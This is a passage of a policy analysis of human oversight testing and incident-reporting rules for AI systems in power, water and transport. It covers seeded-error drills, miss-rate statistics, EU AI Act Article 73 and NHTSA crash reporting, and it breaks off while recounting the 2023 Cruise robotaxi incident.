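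Neither article sets a number of overseers, a response time or a minimum share of errors they must catch. Neither defines "authority" or protects someone who overrides the system by mistake. A provider could meet the requirement on automation bias with a paragraph in the manual, though a warning is much less useful than a workflow that makes checking easy. Six months of logs is also short for a power grid, where a fault that appears only at the summer peak may take a year to recur.

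The "safe state" is harder still. Adaptive traffic lights can return to a fixed timetable, but whether a grid is safe after its voltage controller stops depends on what else is connected. The provider has to design the stop procedure, but only the operating company knows the network. The duty to suspend a risky system is similarly difficult, because a company cannot safely suspend it without a working fallback.

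The vagueness is defensible, because the same articles cover software that screens job applicants and software that controls a gas network, and no single response time could suit both. Until the delayed technical standards supply the detail, an operating company would do better to put its own figures in the purchase contract than to wait for a court to decide what "effectively" means.

The CISA guidance is more specific about industrial equipment, but it is voluntary and also sets few figures. Its firmest advice is that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in industrial settings. In one fictional example, an AI predicts when a generator will fail. The targets are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and 10% better equipment effectiveness, and the only risk listed is replacing equipment too early. The example omits the risk that a generator fails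 after the AI has rated it healthy, and it sets no target for how often maintenance staff catch wrong predictions.

### Four tests

Suppose a water company buys a machine-learning controller that sets the chlorine dose. The company can test its human oversight of the controller in four ways, starting before the controller doses any water.

In a shadow run, the controller receives live readings and proposes doses, but the existing equipment keeps control. Engineers compare the proposed doses with the actual ones and investigate the differences. A difference alone does not mean the new system is wrong, and nobody can observe what its dose would have done to the water. The run must last long enough to include unusual conditions, since a trial from November to February will miss summer algae however many readings it covers. A shadow run tests only the software, because operators do not yet have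 to catch its mistakes.

Seeded-error drills test the people overseeing a system by introducing deliberate errors. The company could feed a false sensor reading to a copy of the controller on a simulator, so that the controller steadily raises the dose, and see whether the operator notices. For a tool that reviews maintenance requests, the company could add wrong recommendations to the ordinary queue, with a safeguard at a later step to stop any from taking effect. Airports have similarly used software for years to insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage.

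The drills should include errors of omission, because a reviewer who rejects bad advice may still miss these. Planted errors should also be spread out. If a system normally makes two errors in 400 actions, a drill that plants 60 in one shift makes errors about 30 times as common, and reviewers will be much more alert than usual. Planting one error per shift for 60 shifts takes two months but gives a more accurate figure for how many errors reviewers normally catch.

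In a timed takeover, a supervisor switches the system off without notice, or makes it fail on a simulator, and times each stage of the operator's response. The company then compares the slowest responses with the time budget. A takeover at three in the morning is a better test than one at ten in the morning, when the engineering staff are in the building.

The last test is an audit of decisions. An independent engineer reassesses the recommendations in a sample of overrides and approvals, without knowing which is which. Auditing only the overrides would show where reviewers were too suspicious but would miss bad recommendations that inattentive reviewers approved.

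### What sixty caught errors prove

If reviewers catch all 60 seeded errors, their true miss rate is probably low, but it need not be zero. Suppose the true miss rate is p. The chance of catching all 60 is then (1 − p)^60. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

If reviewers missed 4.9% of errors, they would have only a 5% chance of a perfect score, and a higher miss rate would make one even less likely. The upper limit on the miss rate is therefore 4.9% at 95% confidence. After a perfect score, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, which here gives 5%.

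| Seeded errors | Missed | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 20 | 0 | 14% |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 60 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |

A company that passes all ten of its yearly drills still cannot rule out that it misses a quarter of errors. If a system makes two errors a day and the upper limit on the share missed is 4.9%, at most about one error gets through every ten days.

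The same formula works for timed takeovers. If all 60 test takeovers finish within the time budget, no more than about 5% of takeovers are likely to come too late. The formula also works for shadow runs. To show that a tool makes fewer than one dangerous proposal in 10,000 cases, engineers would need about 30,000 cases without one, which would take 60 nights if the tool checks 500 requests a night.

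This assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real errors. Sixty copies of the same false sensor reading are closer to one trial than to 60. A team-wide result can also hide a weak operator. If 12 operators face five errors each and catch them all, the upper limit on any one operator's miss rate, based on those five alone, is 45%.

### Why a low override rate proves little

Companies often have one figure to hand, the share of recommendations that people reject. A low rate might mean that the system is good or that the reviewers approve everything. Here are two systems that each propose 400 actions a day, with reviewers who never block a sound action:

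| | Good system, attentive reviewer | Poor system, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions a day | 2 | 20 |
| Share of wrong actions caught | 70% | 7% |
| Overrides a day | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Override rate | 0.35% | 0.35% |
| Errors that pass each day | 0.6 | 18.6 |

Both arrangements have the same override rate, but the second lets through 31 times as many errors. A high override rate is also ambiguous, because it could result from a bad system or a nervous reviewer.

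Auditing approvals helps, though less than one might expect. If an engineer checks 300 approved actions and finds no errors, the error rate among approved actions could still be as high as 1%, or about four errors a day. The good system makes only two errors a day, so the audit would not show that its reviewer had caught any of them. Testing the reviewer with 60 seeded errors would reveal far more, because the reviewer could miss any of them.

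Changes in the override rate are more informative than its level. If the rate halves in the week after a model update, either the system has improved or its mistakes now look more plausible. A new round of seeded errors can help distinguish the two.

### What oversight costs

The best public estimates of staffing and cost come from the legislative analysis of SB 833 that CalMatters reproduces. California's Department of Technology expected to need three permanent staff, at $1.5 million a year after the first year, to run the training and track compliance. The Office of Emergency Services expected to need six, at $2.6 million a year, or about $430,000 for each position, including training, software and security monitoring tools.

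CAL FIRE, California's forestry and fire department, said it already had people overseeing its AI tools but could not estimate what this cost or what the bill's assessments would add. The committee's own guess ranged from hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. That range is too wide to be much use for budgeting, and it suggests that agencies do not record oversight as a separate expense.

Continuous monitoring is probably the largest cost. Staffing one seat around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, and leave, illness and training raise this to five or six. An agency that had to create such a seat for every system would soon lose the savings from automation. Most power and water control rooms already have someone on shift, so the extra cost there is smaller, but only if that person has enough attention left to monitor the automated system too.

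Testing takes comparatively little staff time. If an engineer needs three hours to design, plant and review each seeded error, 60 errors would take 180 hours, about a tenth of one person's working year.

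## Deciding what to report, to whom and by when

Drills with seeded errors measure how many mistakes reviewers miss, but a regulator learns about mistakes missed in real service only if somebody reports them. A law that requires reporting has to set a reporting trigger (the condition that makes an event reportable), a deadline, and an authority to receive the report.

Power, water and transport companies already work under many incident-reporting laws, most of them older than modern AI. If an automated decision system blacked out a city, several authorities would hear about the blackout within a day but might never learn that software caused it.

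### Outcomes, causes and hazards

An outcome trigger depends on the harm done, such as a death or a number of customers without power. In the United States, a power company must file Form DOE-417 with the Department of Energy when more than 50,000 customers lose service for an hour or more. Staff can apply this rule immediately because they can count customers without knowing why the power failed. The rule also covers failures that nobody foresaw.

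But it misses mistakes that a reviewer caught, mistakes that did no damage because the network had spare capacity, and outages below the threshold. Ten five-hour outages affecting 40,000 customers each would add up to 2 million customer-hours without meeting this trigger, while a one-hour outage affecting 60,000 customers would meet it at 60,000 customer-hours.

A cause trigger applies when a particular kind of cause, such as an automated decision system, contributed to an event. *Utility Infrastructure AI Safety, Oversight, and Workforce Protection Act* (2026), a staff analysis by the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, describes one in California's SB 1011 as Senator McNerney introduced it. The bill would have given a utility 24 hours to report an outage of more than 500 customers that resulted from such a system's output. The same deadline would have applied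 if the output led to equipment damage, a safety hazard, or a wrong switching action, map update or configuration change that affected safety or reliability.

A trigger like this can catch a wrong map that has not yet hurt anyone, but only if somebody recognises the software's part in the event. It also depends heavily on how a reportable event is defined. NERC's standard CIP-008-6 requires grid companies to report cyberattacks on their important computers. They filed sixteen reports in the standard's first four years, and none met its definition of a "Reportable Cyber Security Incident", according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026). The count alone does not show whether the grid had few serious attacks or the definition is too narrow.

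A hazard trigger covers near misses. EU airlines, for example, must report occurrences that may pose a significant safety risk, even if nobody was hurt. These reports can reveal a fault before it does harm, and near misses are usually far more common than accidents. But somebody has to notice each near miss and judge it worth reporting, and an authority can receive more reports than its staff can read.

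Suppose a utility's switching adviser makes 100 wrong recommendations in a year. Reviewers reject 70 of them. Of the 30 they carry out, 24 do no harm, five cut off 2,000 customers each and one cuts off 60,000. In the same year, trees, storms and vehicles cause 300 other outages of more than 500 customers, two of which exceed 50,000. Leaving aside how long each outage lasts, the triggers produce these reports:

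| Trigger | Reports in the year | Reports that involve the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Outage of more than 50,000 customers | 3 | 1 |
| Outage of more than 500 customers | 306 | 6 |
| Outage of more than 500 customers to which software contributed | Up to 6 | Up to 6 |
| Any wrong recommendation | Up to 100 | Up to 100 |

The last figure would more likely be about 76, because nobody has much reason to look into the 24 that did no harm. The low outage threshold produces 306 reports, six of them useful, and the authority can identify those six only if the form has a question about software.

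No single trigger is good enough. A sensible law would use outcomes to trigger urgent reports, because they need no investigation, and would require a monthly batch report of the errors that reviewers caught. SB 833's deleted scheme covered both outcomes and near misses, but it required the same kind of individual report for each.

### Why the cause is often unknown at the deadline

When a line trips, control room operators first work to restore service. Engineers then collect records from the protective relays and SCADA and put them in time order. These records show which circuit breaker opened, when, and whether a relay or a command opened it.

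If a control-room operator accepts an AI recommendation and sends the command, the SCADA log may show only an ordinary command from the operator's workstation. The recommendation, the model's input data and the model version are in another system, perhaps on the vendor's servers. An engineer who doesn't know the AI was in use may never ask for these records.

Even with all the records, the engineers have to decide whether the software contributed. The European Commission proposes to treat an AI failure as a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. To apply this test to a switching order, engineers might have to simulate the grid with a different order and judge whether the operator would have made the same mistake unaided. This takes weeks for a moderately complicated event, and the expert panel on the Iberian blackout needed almost 11 months to publish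 its final report.

Regulators need an early warning, so the first report should contain only what staff can find out quickly: the place, the time, the harm, and whether any automated decision system was in use. "Not yet known" should be an acceptable answer. It is much easier to establish whether a system was in use than whether it caused the harm, and US crash reporting for automated vehicles relies on whether it was in use. A report on the cause can follow.

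SB 1011 included part of this design. After the 24-hour report, a utility would have had 30 days to submit a detailed root-cause analysis, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1011* (2026), a summary on a bill-tracking site. But the 24-hour report would have been required only if the software had led to the outage, so a utility that didn't suspect the software on the first day would not have filed one.

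### Ten reporting regimes

The table simplifies each set of rules. Most have further triggers and exceptions.

| Regime | Main trigger | First report | Recipient | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US electricity, DOE-417 | More than 50,000 customers off for an hour, 300 MW lost for 15 minutes, attacks and other listed events | 1 hour, 6 hours or the next business day, by type of event | Department of Energy | Final report within 72 hours |
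| US electricity, EOP-004 | Listed grid events, such as 300 MW of demand lost for 15 minutes (200 MW for smaller companies) | 24 hours or the end of the next business day, whichever is later | NERC and others | None required; NERC has a voluntary analysis programme |
| California utilities | Death, hospitalisation, major damage, heavy news coverage or a wildfire investigation | 2 hours in working time, 4 hours outside it | California Public Utilities Commission | Written account within 20 business days |
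| US nuclear plants | Emergencies, certain shutdowns, and conditions that could have disabled a safety function | 1, 4 or 8 hours | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Written report within 60 days |
| US drinking water | Contamination or treatment failure that could soon harm health | 24 hours for the most urgent class | Customers and the state regulator | Proof of the notice to the state within 10 days |
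| Drinking water in England and Wales | Events that threaten quality or supply, or are likely to worry the public | As soon as possible | Drinking Water Inspectorate | Written report in about three days, a fuller one in about a month |
| EU aviation | Listed occurrences that may pose a significant safety risk | 72 hours for staff to tell the company, then 72 hours for the company | National aviation authority | First analysis within 30 days, final one normally within three months |
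| EU cybersecurity, NIS2 | An incident that causes or could cause severe disruption of a service | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 | National cyber response team or authority | Final report a month after the notification |
| EU critical entities | Actual or possible significant disruption of an essential service | 24 hours | National authority | Detailed report within a month |
| US cybersecurity, CIRCIA | Substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours, or 24 for a payment | CISA | Updates when important facts change |

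None of these triggers mentions AI or automated decisions. The first reports are mostly about harm, and a cause would appear in the follow-up reports.

The US drinking-water rules stand out because their urgent notice goes to customers. The notice is meant to stop people drinking the water, so it has to describe the problem, the health risk and what people should do, but it does not have to explain why the chlorine failed. The English and Welsh trigger for public concern is useful because complaints could bring an event to the inspectors when a health threshold would not, for example if a controller makes the water taste odd for a day without making it unsafe.

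Most of these rules have been in force for years, but several were unsettled in December 2026. CIRCIA, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, still had no final rule. CISA sent one to the White House for review on 1 October, a year after Congress's deadline, and the review was still pending on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

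The nuclear reporting deadlines in the table could also change, because a presidential order of May 2025 required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to finish a wholesale revision of its rules within 18 months. In England and Wales, the government plans to merge the Drinking Water Inspectorate into a single new water regulator.

The reporting duty under the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive begins ten months after a company learns that it has been designated a critical entity. Governments had until 17 July 2026 to identify their critical entities, so for many companies the duty will begin in the first half of 2027.

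NIS2 already applies through national laws, which many countries passed late. On 21 October 2026 EU governments agreed a position on simplifying cyber incident reporting (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but it is only a negotiating position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). Talks in the European Parliament have paused at least once because of divisions in its largest political group, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a page from Svenskt Näringsliv, a Swedish business federation that favours the changes.

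Companies often complain that they have to report the same event several times. In July 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, convened a panel that included two trade association representatives from the energy industry. They named eight federal regulations that they considered duplicative or conflicting, according to Ampyx Cyber. The views of two people are weak evidence about the whole sector. The office had counted 19 federal cybersecurity regulations for energy, only two of which required incident reports.

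NERC already accepts the DOE-417 form for reports under EOP-004 and CIP-008-6, so a company can fill in one form for several reporting duties. This makes the form a good place for a question about automated decision systems.

### Article 73 of the AI Act

The AI Act's reporting duty starts from the cause. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report a "serious incident" to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, in the country where the incident occurred. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to certain harms. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, from a nonprofit that hosts an annotated copy of the Act, sets these limits:

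| Harm | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |
| Breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

The limit is also two days for a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach that harms people in several countries. All these limits are maximums, and the provider must report immediately once it has established that the AI caused the harm or that this is reasonably likely. If someone has died, it must report as soon as it suspects that the AI caused the death. It may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

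It is less clear when the reporting period starts. The Act counts from the day the provider, or in some cases the operating company, "becomes aware of the serious incident", and defines an event as a serious incident only if an AI system led to the harm. A provider could therefore argue that it knew about a power cut on Monday but became aware of a serious incident only three weeks later, when its engineers traced the cut to the model. A regulator would probably reject this argument if the provider had ignored obvious signs, but it still gives providers a reason to investigate slowly.

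The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published for comment in September 2025, adds a deadline for operating companies. A company that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider within 24 hours, and it must take over the provider's duties if the provider does not answer within another 24. A company that uses both periods in full reaches the two-day limit for reporting an infrastructure disruption, measured from when it first knew of the disruption, just as it learns that it must write the report itself. It should therefore call the provider at once and draft the report while it waits.

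After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must tell the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission counts software updates, configuration changes and modified log files among such alterations. A control room may want its vendor to restore last month's version of a faulty model within the hour, so the vendor first needs to save a copy of the faulty version and its logs.

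The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the report, and national authorities must immediately notify the Commission of any serious incident. This sharing of reports is the main advantage over the older regimes. If a model misjudges line loads in Portugal, a report about it could lead to a warning for a company in Finland that uses the same model.

### When a national blackout is not a serious incident

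The two-day rule covers only disruption that is both serious and irreversible. The European Commission interprets "serious" broadly, to include a possible imminent threat to life, the destruction of key infrastructure, or "disruption in social and economic activities". Almost any large power cut would therefore count as serious.

"Irreversible" is much narrower. The draft suggests considering whether the disruption involves:

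- infrastructure that has to be rebuilt, or specialised equipment that is destroyed and not readily available
- contamination of water, soil or air
- essential records that nobody can reliably restore
- a disabled rail junction, substation or similar node that would take years to repair or replace
- a lost satellite that would take years to replace

Suppose a faulty AI voltage controller blacks out a country of 10 million people. Staff restore power to the last customers after 16 hours, about as long as the 2025 blackout lasted in parts of Spain, and no equipment is damaged. The disruption is serious, but because everything that stopped is working again the next day, it is not irreversible under the draft's criteria, and the two-day duty does not apply.

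Now suppose another AI error destroys a large transformer at a substation that serves 5,000 homes. Staff reconnect the homes through another line within five hours, but a replacement transformer will take three years to arrive. This event probably does qualify, because it destroyed specialised equipment that is not readily available. The homes lost at most 25,000 home-hours of supply, whereas people lost 80 million person-hours in the blackout if they were without power for eight hours on average.

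A national blackout caused by AI might still be reportable because of its side effects, rather than because the country lost its electricity. People sometimes die in long power cuts, for example from the fumes of a generator used indoors. The Act covers indirect harm, so if even one person died this way, the provider would have ten days to report the blackout. If the metal in a single aluminium smelter solidified and ruined the equipment, the provider would have 15 days because of the damage to property.

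Without a high threshold, authorities could receive a report for every brief outage involving AI, even though other regulators already track outages. But repair time is a poor measure of urgency. A fault that could recur tomorrow at every company using the same model needs a faster warning than one that has already destroyed the only transformer it could damage. A threshold in customer-hours, combined with a duty to report any fault likely to recur elsewhere, would serve regulators better.

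The Commission cannot fix this alone, because the word "irreversible" is in the Act. Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 but, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), did not change the definition of a serious incident.

### The exemption for power, water and road traffic

Another part of the draft would make the two-day rule almost irrelevant to the infrastructure it seems meant for. Article 73 requires providers that already have "equivalent" reporting duties under other EU laws to report only breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights.

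The European Commission reasons in its draft that power, gas, heating, water, road traffic and digital infrastructure all fall under NIS2 and the critical-entities directive. It concludes that, for high-risk AI in these sectors, Article 73 covers only fundamental-rights breaches. Its examples include an AI system that cuts off power to low-income areas first because it uses a proxy for household income, and one that delays pipe repairs in certain ethnic neighbourhoods. On this reading, a provider whose AI system caused a power shortage would not have to report it under Article 73 unless the system also breached fundamental rights.

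This goes further than the Act. The exemption in Article 73 depends on whether the *provider* has equivalent duties, whereas the Commission applies it to whole sectors. A grid company that builds its own AI is both provider and operating company, so the exemption could apply to it. But a software firm does not usually become a critical entity by selling a switching adviser to a grid company. The grid company has to report the disruption, while the software firm has no equivalent duty to report on its product.

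The other laws also cover different events. Suppose an AI system that times a pedestrian crossing allows too few seconds and a car kills someone, but traffic is moving again within the hour. The critical-entities directive would not apply because no essential service was significantly disrupted, and NIS2 would not apply because no computer system was compromised in the way it covers. Article 73 would normally require a report within ten days because someone died, but under the Commission's reading the provider would probably not have to report anything. Although the right to life is in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, the draft limits the fundamental-rights category to interference "on a large scale".

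The draft seems inconsistent on this point because it lists disabled substations and contaminated water as signs of an irreversible disruption but exempts the systems most likely to cause them. The two-day infrastructure rule would still apply when a high-risk system from another sector disrupted infrastructure, but that must be rare.

The Commission's motive is reasonable, since no company wants to report one blackout to three authorities in the same two days. A better solution would be to let one report fulfil every reporting duty, provided that the company states in it whether AI was in use and the recipient forwards it to the market surveillance authority.

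### Whether the other laws would reveal the AI

The exemption would do little harm if reports under the other laws showed that AI was involved. They might, but nothing guarantees it.

Under the critical-entities directive, the notification must include the available information about the nature, cause and possible consequences of the disruption. A company could truthfully write in its 24-hour notification that a switching error overloaded a line. The detailed report a month later could explain that an AI system had recommended the switching, if the company had found this out and thought it relevant.

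NIS2 is a weaker route because it may not cover an AI adviser that runs normally but gives bad advice. It defines an incident as an event that compromises data, or services that network and information systems offer or make accessible, and bad advice does not obviously compromise either. If the company decides that the event is not a NIS2 incident, NIS2 does not require it to write a final report, which would have to give the type of threat or the root cause that probably triggered the incident.

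Both kinds of report also go to authorities whose main concern is keeping services running or stopping attackers. The draft does not require these authorities to pass AI-related reports to the market surveillance authority. Six grid companies in six countries could each report a switching error, and no authority would have the information to see that they had all bought the same product.

Operating companies may still have to report serious incidents, because the exemption in Article 73 is written for providers. Article 26 separately requires an operating company that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider and then the market surveillance authority. But this duty would not cover the national blackout above, which is not a serious incident unless it has side effects such as a death. Companies would also have an obvious argument that the Commission cannot have meant to exempt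 the provider, which knows the product, but not its customer.

### When Article 73 takes effect

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on incident reporting by 2 August 2025, but the draft appeared almost two months late. The comment period ended on 7 November 2025, and companies expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). The Commission had apparently still not issued the final version by early December 2026, so the sector exemption remains a proposal. In the draft, the Commission also promised to explain later how some of the overlapping duties fit together.

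Sources disagree about whether the duty to report incidents has begun. Digital Policy Alert's database of technology laws lists it as in force from 2 August 2026, in the entry *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* (2026). The *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, give 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and the other listed uses.

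The disagreement comes from the wording of the July 2026 amendments. They postpone the sections of the Act that define high-risk systems and set most of the duties for them, but not Article 73, which is in a later chapter. Read alone, Article 73 therefore began to apply in August 2026. But the Act's exemption for systems in use before 2 December 2027 also covers reporting, so the Latvian date is the right one in practice. Providers will also not have to report failures of older systems at private companies, however serious, unless their design changes significantly after that date.

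### Sixty thousand customers for five hours

At 14:00 on a weekday, an AI adviser at a large private utility in California recommends opening a circuit breaker so that a crew can work on a line. It wrongly treats a second line, already out for repair, as available. The control-room operator approves the recommendation. A third line overloads and trips, and 60,000 customers lose power until 19:00. Nobody is hurt and no equipment is damaged.

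The table shows how the main rules apply to this event. The last three rows cover the event as if it had happened at a European grid company designated as a critical entity, after the AI Act's high-risk rules had taken effect.

| Rule | Reportable? | First report due | Would the reports mention the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California incident rule | Probably, because of news coverage | About two hours after heavy coverage begins, or four outside working hours | Perhaps, in the written account |
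| DOE-417 | Yes, over 50,000 customers for more than an hour | 20:00 the same day | Perhaps, in the final report |
| EOP-004 | Probably not | None | No |
| CIRCIA, once in force | No, because nobody attacked the system | None | No |
| SB 1011 as introduced | Yes | 14:00 the next day, if staff have identified the AI's part | Yes |
| EU critical-entities directive | Probably, depending on national thresholds | 24 hours after the company becomes aware | Perhaps, in the detailed report |
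| NIS2 | Doubtful | 24 hours, if it applies | Perhaps, in the final report |
| AI Act, Article 73 | No, because the disruption is reversible | None | No |

EOP-004 probably does not apply because 60,000 Californian customers typically use between 100 and 200 MW, less than the 300 MW that triggers a report from a large company. California has separate rules for major outages, but state law defines these as affecting at least 10% of a utility's customers, so an outage at a utility with five million customers would have to affect at least 500,000 of them.

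The event could also lead to reports in other sectors. A water works without backup power might lose water pressure and have to warn customers that the water may be unsafe. If a nuclear plant lost its outside power supply and shut down, its operator would have to call the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Each authority would have a report about its own sector, and the water works would have no way of knowing that the problem began with an AI adviser.

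If someone who depended on a home ventilator died during the outage, California's two-hour rule would almost certainly apply. In Europe, the AI's provider would have ten days to report the death under the text of Article 73, but would have no duty to report it under the Commission's draft.

The staff analysis of SB 1011 argued that the bill's 24-hour deadline might be looser than California's existing rules. That is true of this event, which the utilities commission should hear about the same afternoon. But if the same error caused a 2,000-customer outage, there would probably be little news coverage and no urgent report required under the existing rules. SB 1011 would have required one. It would also have covered the mistaken switching even if nobody had lost power, as long as the switching affected safety or reliability. The bill lapsed, so no rule that applies in California in December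 2026 specifically requires the utility to report the AI's part.

That part is most likely to be left out of Form DOE-417. The form's list of causes includes severe weather, equipment failure, cyber events and operator action, but not automated decision systems. A control-room operator did open the breaker, so "operator action" would be accurate. The federal record would then attribute the outage to the person who accepted the recommendation, and an analyst counting AI-related outages would miss it.

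The Department of Energy could easily fix this when it next renews its approval for the form, which US agencies must do at least every three years. It could add a question asking whether an automated decision system recommended or carried out any action on the affected equipment in the hour before the event. The utility could answer "not yet known" at 20:00, but in the final report three days later it would have to give a definite answer or explain why it still could not.

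## A working example: crash reports for automated vehicles

The federal form for reporting power cuts has no question about whether software was involved. For car crashes, the US road regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has collected similar information since June 2021. Its Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes in which an automated system was driving or helping to drive, whether or not the system was to blame. Companies have filed thousands of reports on this single class of automated decision system, including a notorious one in which the company left out the most important fact.

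### Who reports, and which crashes

The order covers two kinds of system. An automated driving system, such as the one in a Waymo robotaxi, does all the driving in at least some conditions. A driver-assistance system of the kind engineers call "Level 2" can steer, brake and accelerate at the same time, but the driver must watch the road throughout.

Only companies that NHTSA has named and served with the order have to report. In May 2026 there were 106, including carmakers, software developers, parts suppliers and robotaxi operators. Car owners and dealers do not have to report.

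A crash counts if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. This stops a company from avoiding a report because its software disengaged a second before impact. A crash can count even if the automated vehicle doesn't touch anything. If a robotaxi brakes sharply and two other cars collide behind it, the crash counts as long as somebody alleges that the robotaxi contributed.

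NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets these deadlines:

| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | 5 days | No report |
| Other property damage above $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
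| Less damage, if the vehicle hit something or was the only one involved | 15th of the next month | No report |

The deadlines start when a company has "notice" of a crash, which can come from a news story, lawsuit or customer complaint, even if the company has not verified it. This avoids the uncertainty in Article 73 of the EU's AI Act about when the reporting period starts. A company with incomplete information must file what it has. If it learns something materially new about a crash with a five-day deadline, it must update the report by the 15th of the following month.

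The maximum penalty is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. A report one week late could therefore cost about $195,000, compared with $500 under the scheme that legislators deleted from California's SB 833.

### What the public can see

NHTSA publishes the reports every month as spreadsheets. They give the company, the vehicle model, the road conditions, what the vehicle hit and a written narrative. To protect privacy, NHTSA removes personal details, the day of the month and the last six digits of the vehicle's identification number.

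A company can also ask NHTSA to withhold three items as confidential business information: the software version, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. These are among the most useful items on the form. Without the version, outside researchers cannot tell whether a software update preceded a run of crashes, and without the narrative they often cannot tell who hit whom. Tesla routinely withheld its narratives, at least until 2025. NHTSA's investigators see the full reports, but the agency cannot share confidential items with state governments, even though the states license these vehicles or respond to their crashes.

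### The 2025 amendment and the 2026 review

The current version took effect on 16 June 2025. It extended the deadline for the most serious crashes from one day to five and added the $1,000 threshold. Companies no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash merely because a vehicle needed towing. They also no longer have to file a monthly report when they have nothing to report, or send a second report on a crash that another company has already described fully.

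Most of these changes removed paperwork of little value. Dropping tow-away crashes involving driver assistance is harder to defend, because a car can hit a barrier hard enough to need towing without setting off an airbag. The changes also make trends hard to interpret, since reports could fall after June 2025 even if the vehicles had not improved.

NHTSA reviewed its crash-reporting order in 2026 and left it unchanged, according to its May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). It had received 14 comments, most supportive. AAMVA, which represents state motor vehicle agencies, backed a three-year extension. Some commenters wanted companies to report their mileage and near misses, and others wanted independent checks on the reports. NHTSA described the order as an early-warning mechanism, not a scorecard, and declined all three requests, mainly because of the burden on companies.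 It also worried that independent checks would delay the reports.

The order expires in April 2028, three years after NHTSA issued the current version, but NHTSA plans to make it a permanent regulation. The federal government is separately developing safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

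The reporting burden is small so far. NHTSA expects about 9,574 filings a year: 5,425 first reports on automated driving, 3,704 on driver assistance and 445 updates. At two hours each, they would take about 19,000 hours, the work of roughly ten full-time employees across the industry. Reporting each company's monthly mileage as well would add little work for robotaxi operators, which know exactly how far their cars have driven. Reporting near misses would take much more work.

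### Why raw counts cannot rank companies

Suppose three robotaxi companies file these reports in a year. The rate is the number of reports divided by millions of miles driven.

| Company | Reports | Miles driven | Reports per million miles | 95% range for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30 million | 2 | 1.5 to 2.6 |
| B | 12 | 2 million | 6 | 3.1 to 10.5 |
| C | 1 | 100,000 | 10 | 0.3 to 56 |

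Company A reported five times as many crashes as company B, but B's crash rate is three times as high as A's. Company C has the highest rate, but it is based on a single crash, so C could be safer than A or far more dangerous than B. The ranges assume that crashes are independent of one another.

The order does not require companies to report the mileage needed for this calculation. Some, including Waymo, publish it themselves, but even correct rates are hard to compare because a mile in central San Francisco has more hazards than a mile of desert highway.

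Companies also differ in how they learn of crashes. Robotaxi operators own their cars and receive detailed sensor data from them. Most cars with driver assistance belong to private owners, and some of these cars send little or no crash data to the manufacturer. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the page where the agency publishes the crash reporting data, warns that a manufacturer may never learn of a crash unless the owner reports it.

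This can badly distort a comparison. Suppose the driver-assistance systems of two carmakers each have 100 reportable crashes in 50 million miles. One carmaker receives data automatically and learns of 95, while the other relies on complaints and learns of 30. Their published rates would be 1.9 and 0.6 per million miles, so the second would look about three times as safe, though both are equally safe. The order does not correct for this, because it requires a company to pass on new information it receives but not to look for it.

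Duplicates are a smaller problem. One crash can produce several versions of a report, or reports from two companies. NHTSA adds an identifier to link them, but this can fail when a vehicle number is missing or wrong. Companies have also sometimes labelled driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) presents NHTSA's own analysis of the reports as descriptive statistics and makes no safety claims.

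### What Cruise left out

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors. The driverless car braked but hit her and stopped on top of her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, as it would after a minor crash. It dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, before stopping again. The Nissan's driver fled, and the woman survived with serious injuries.

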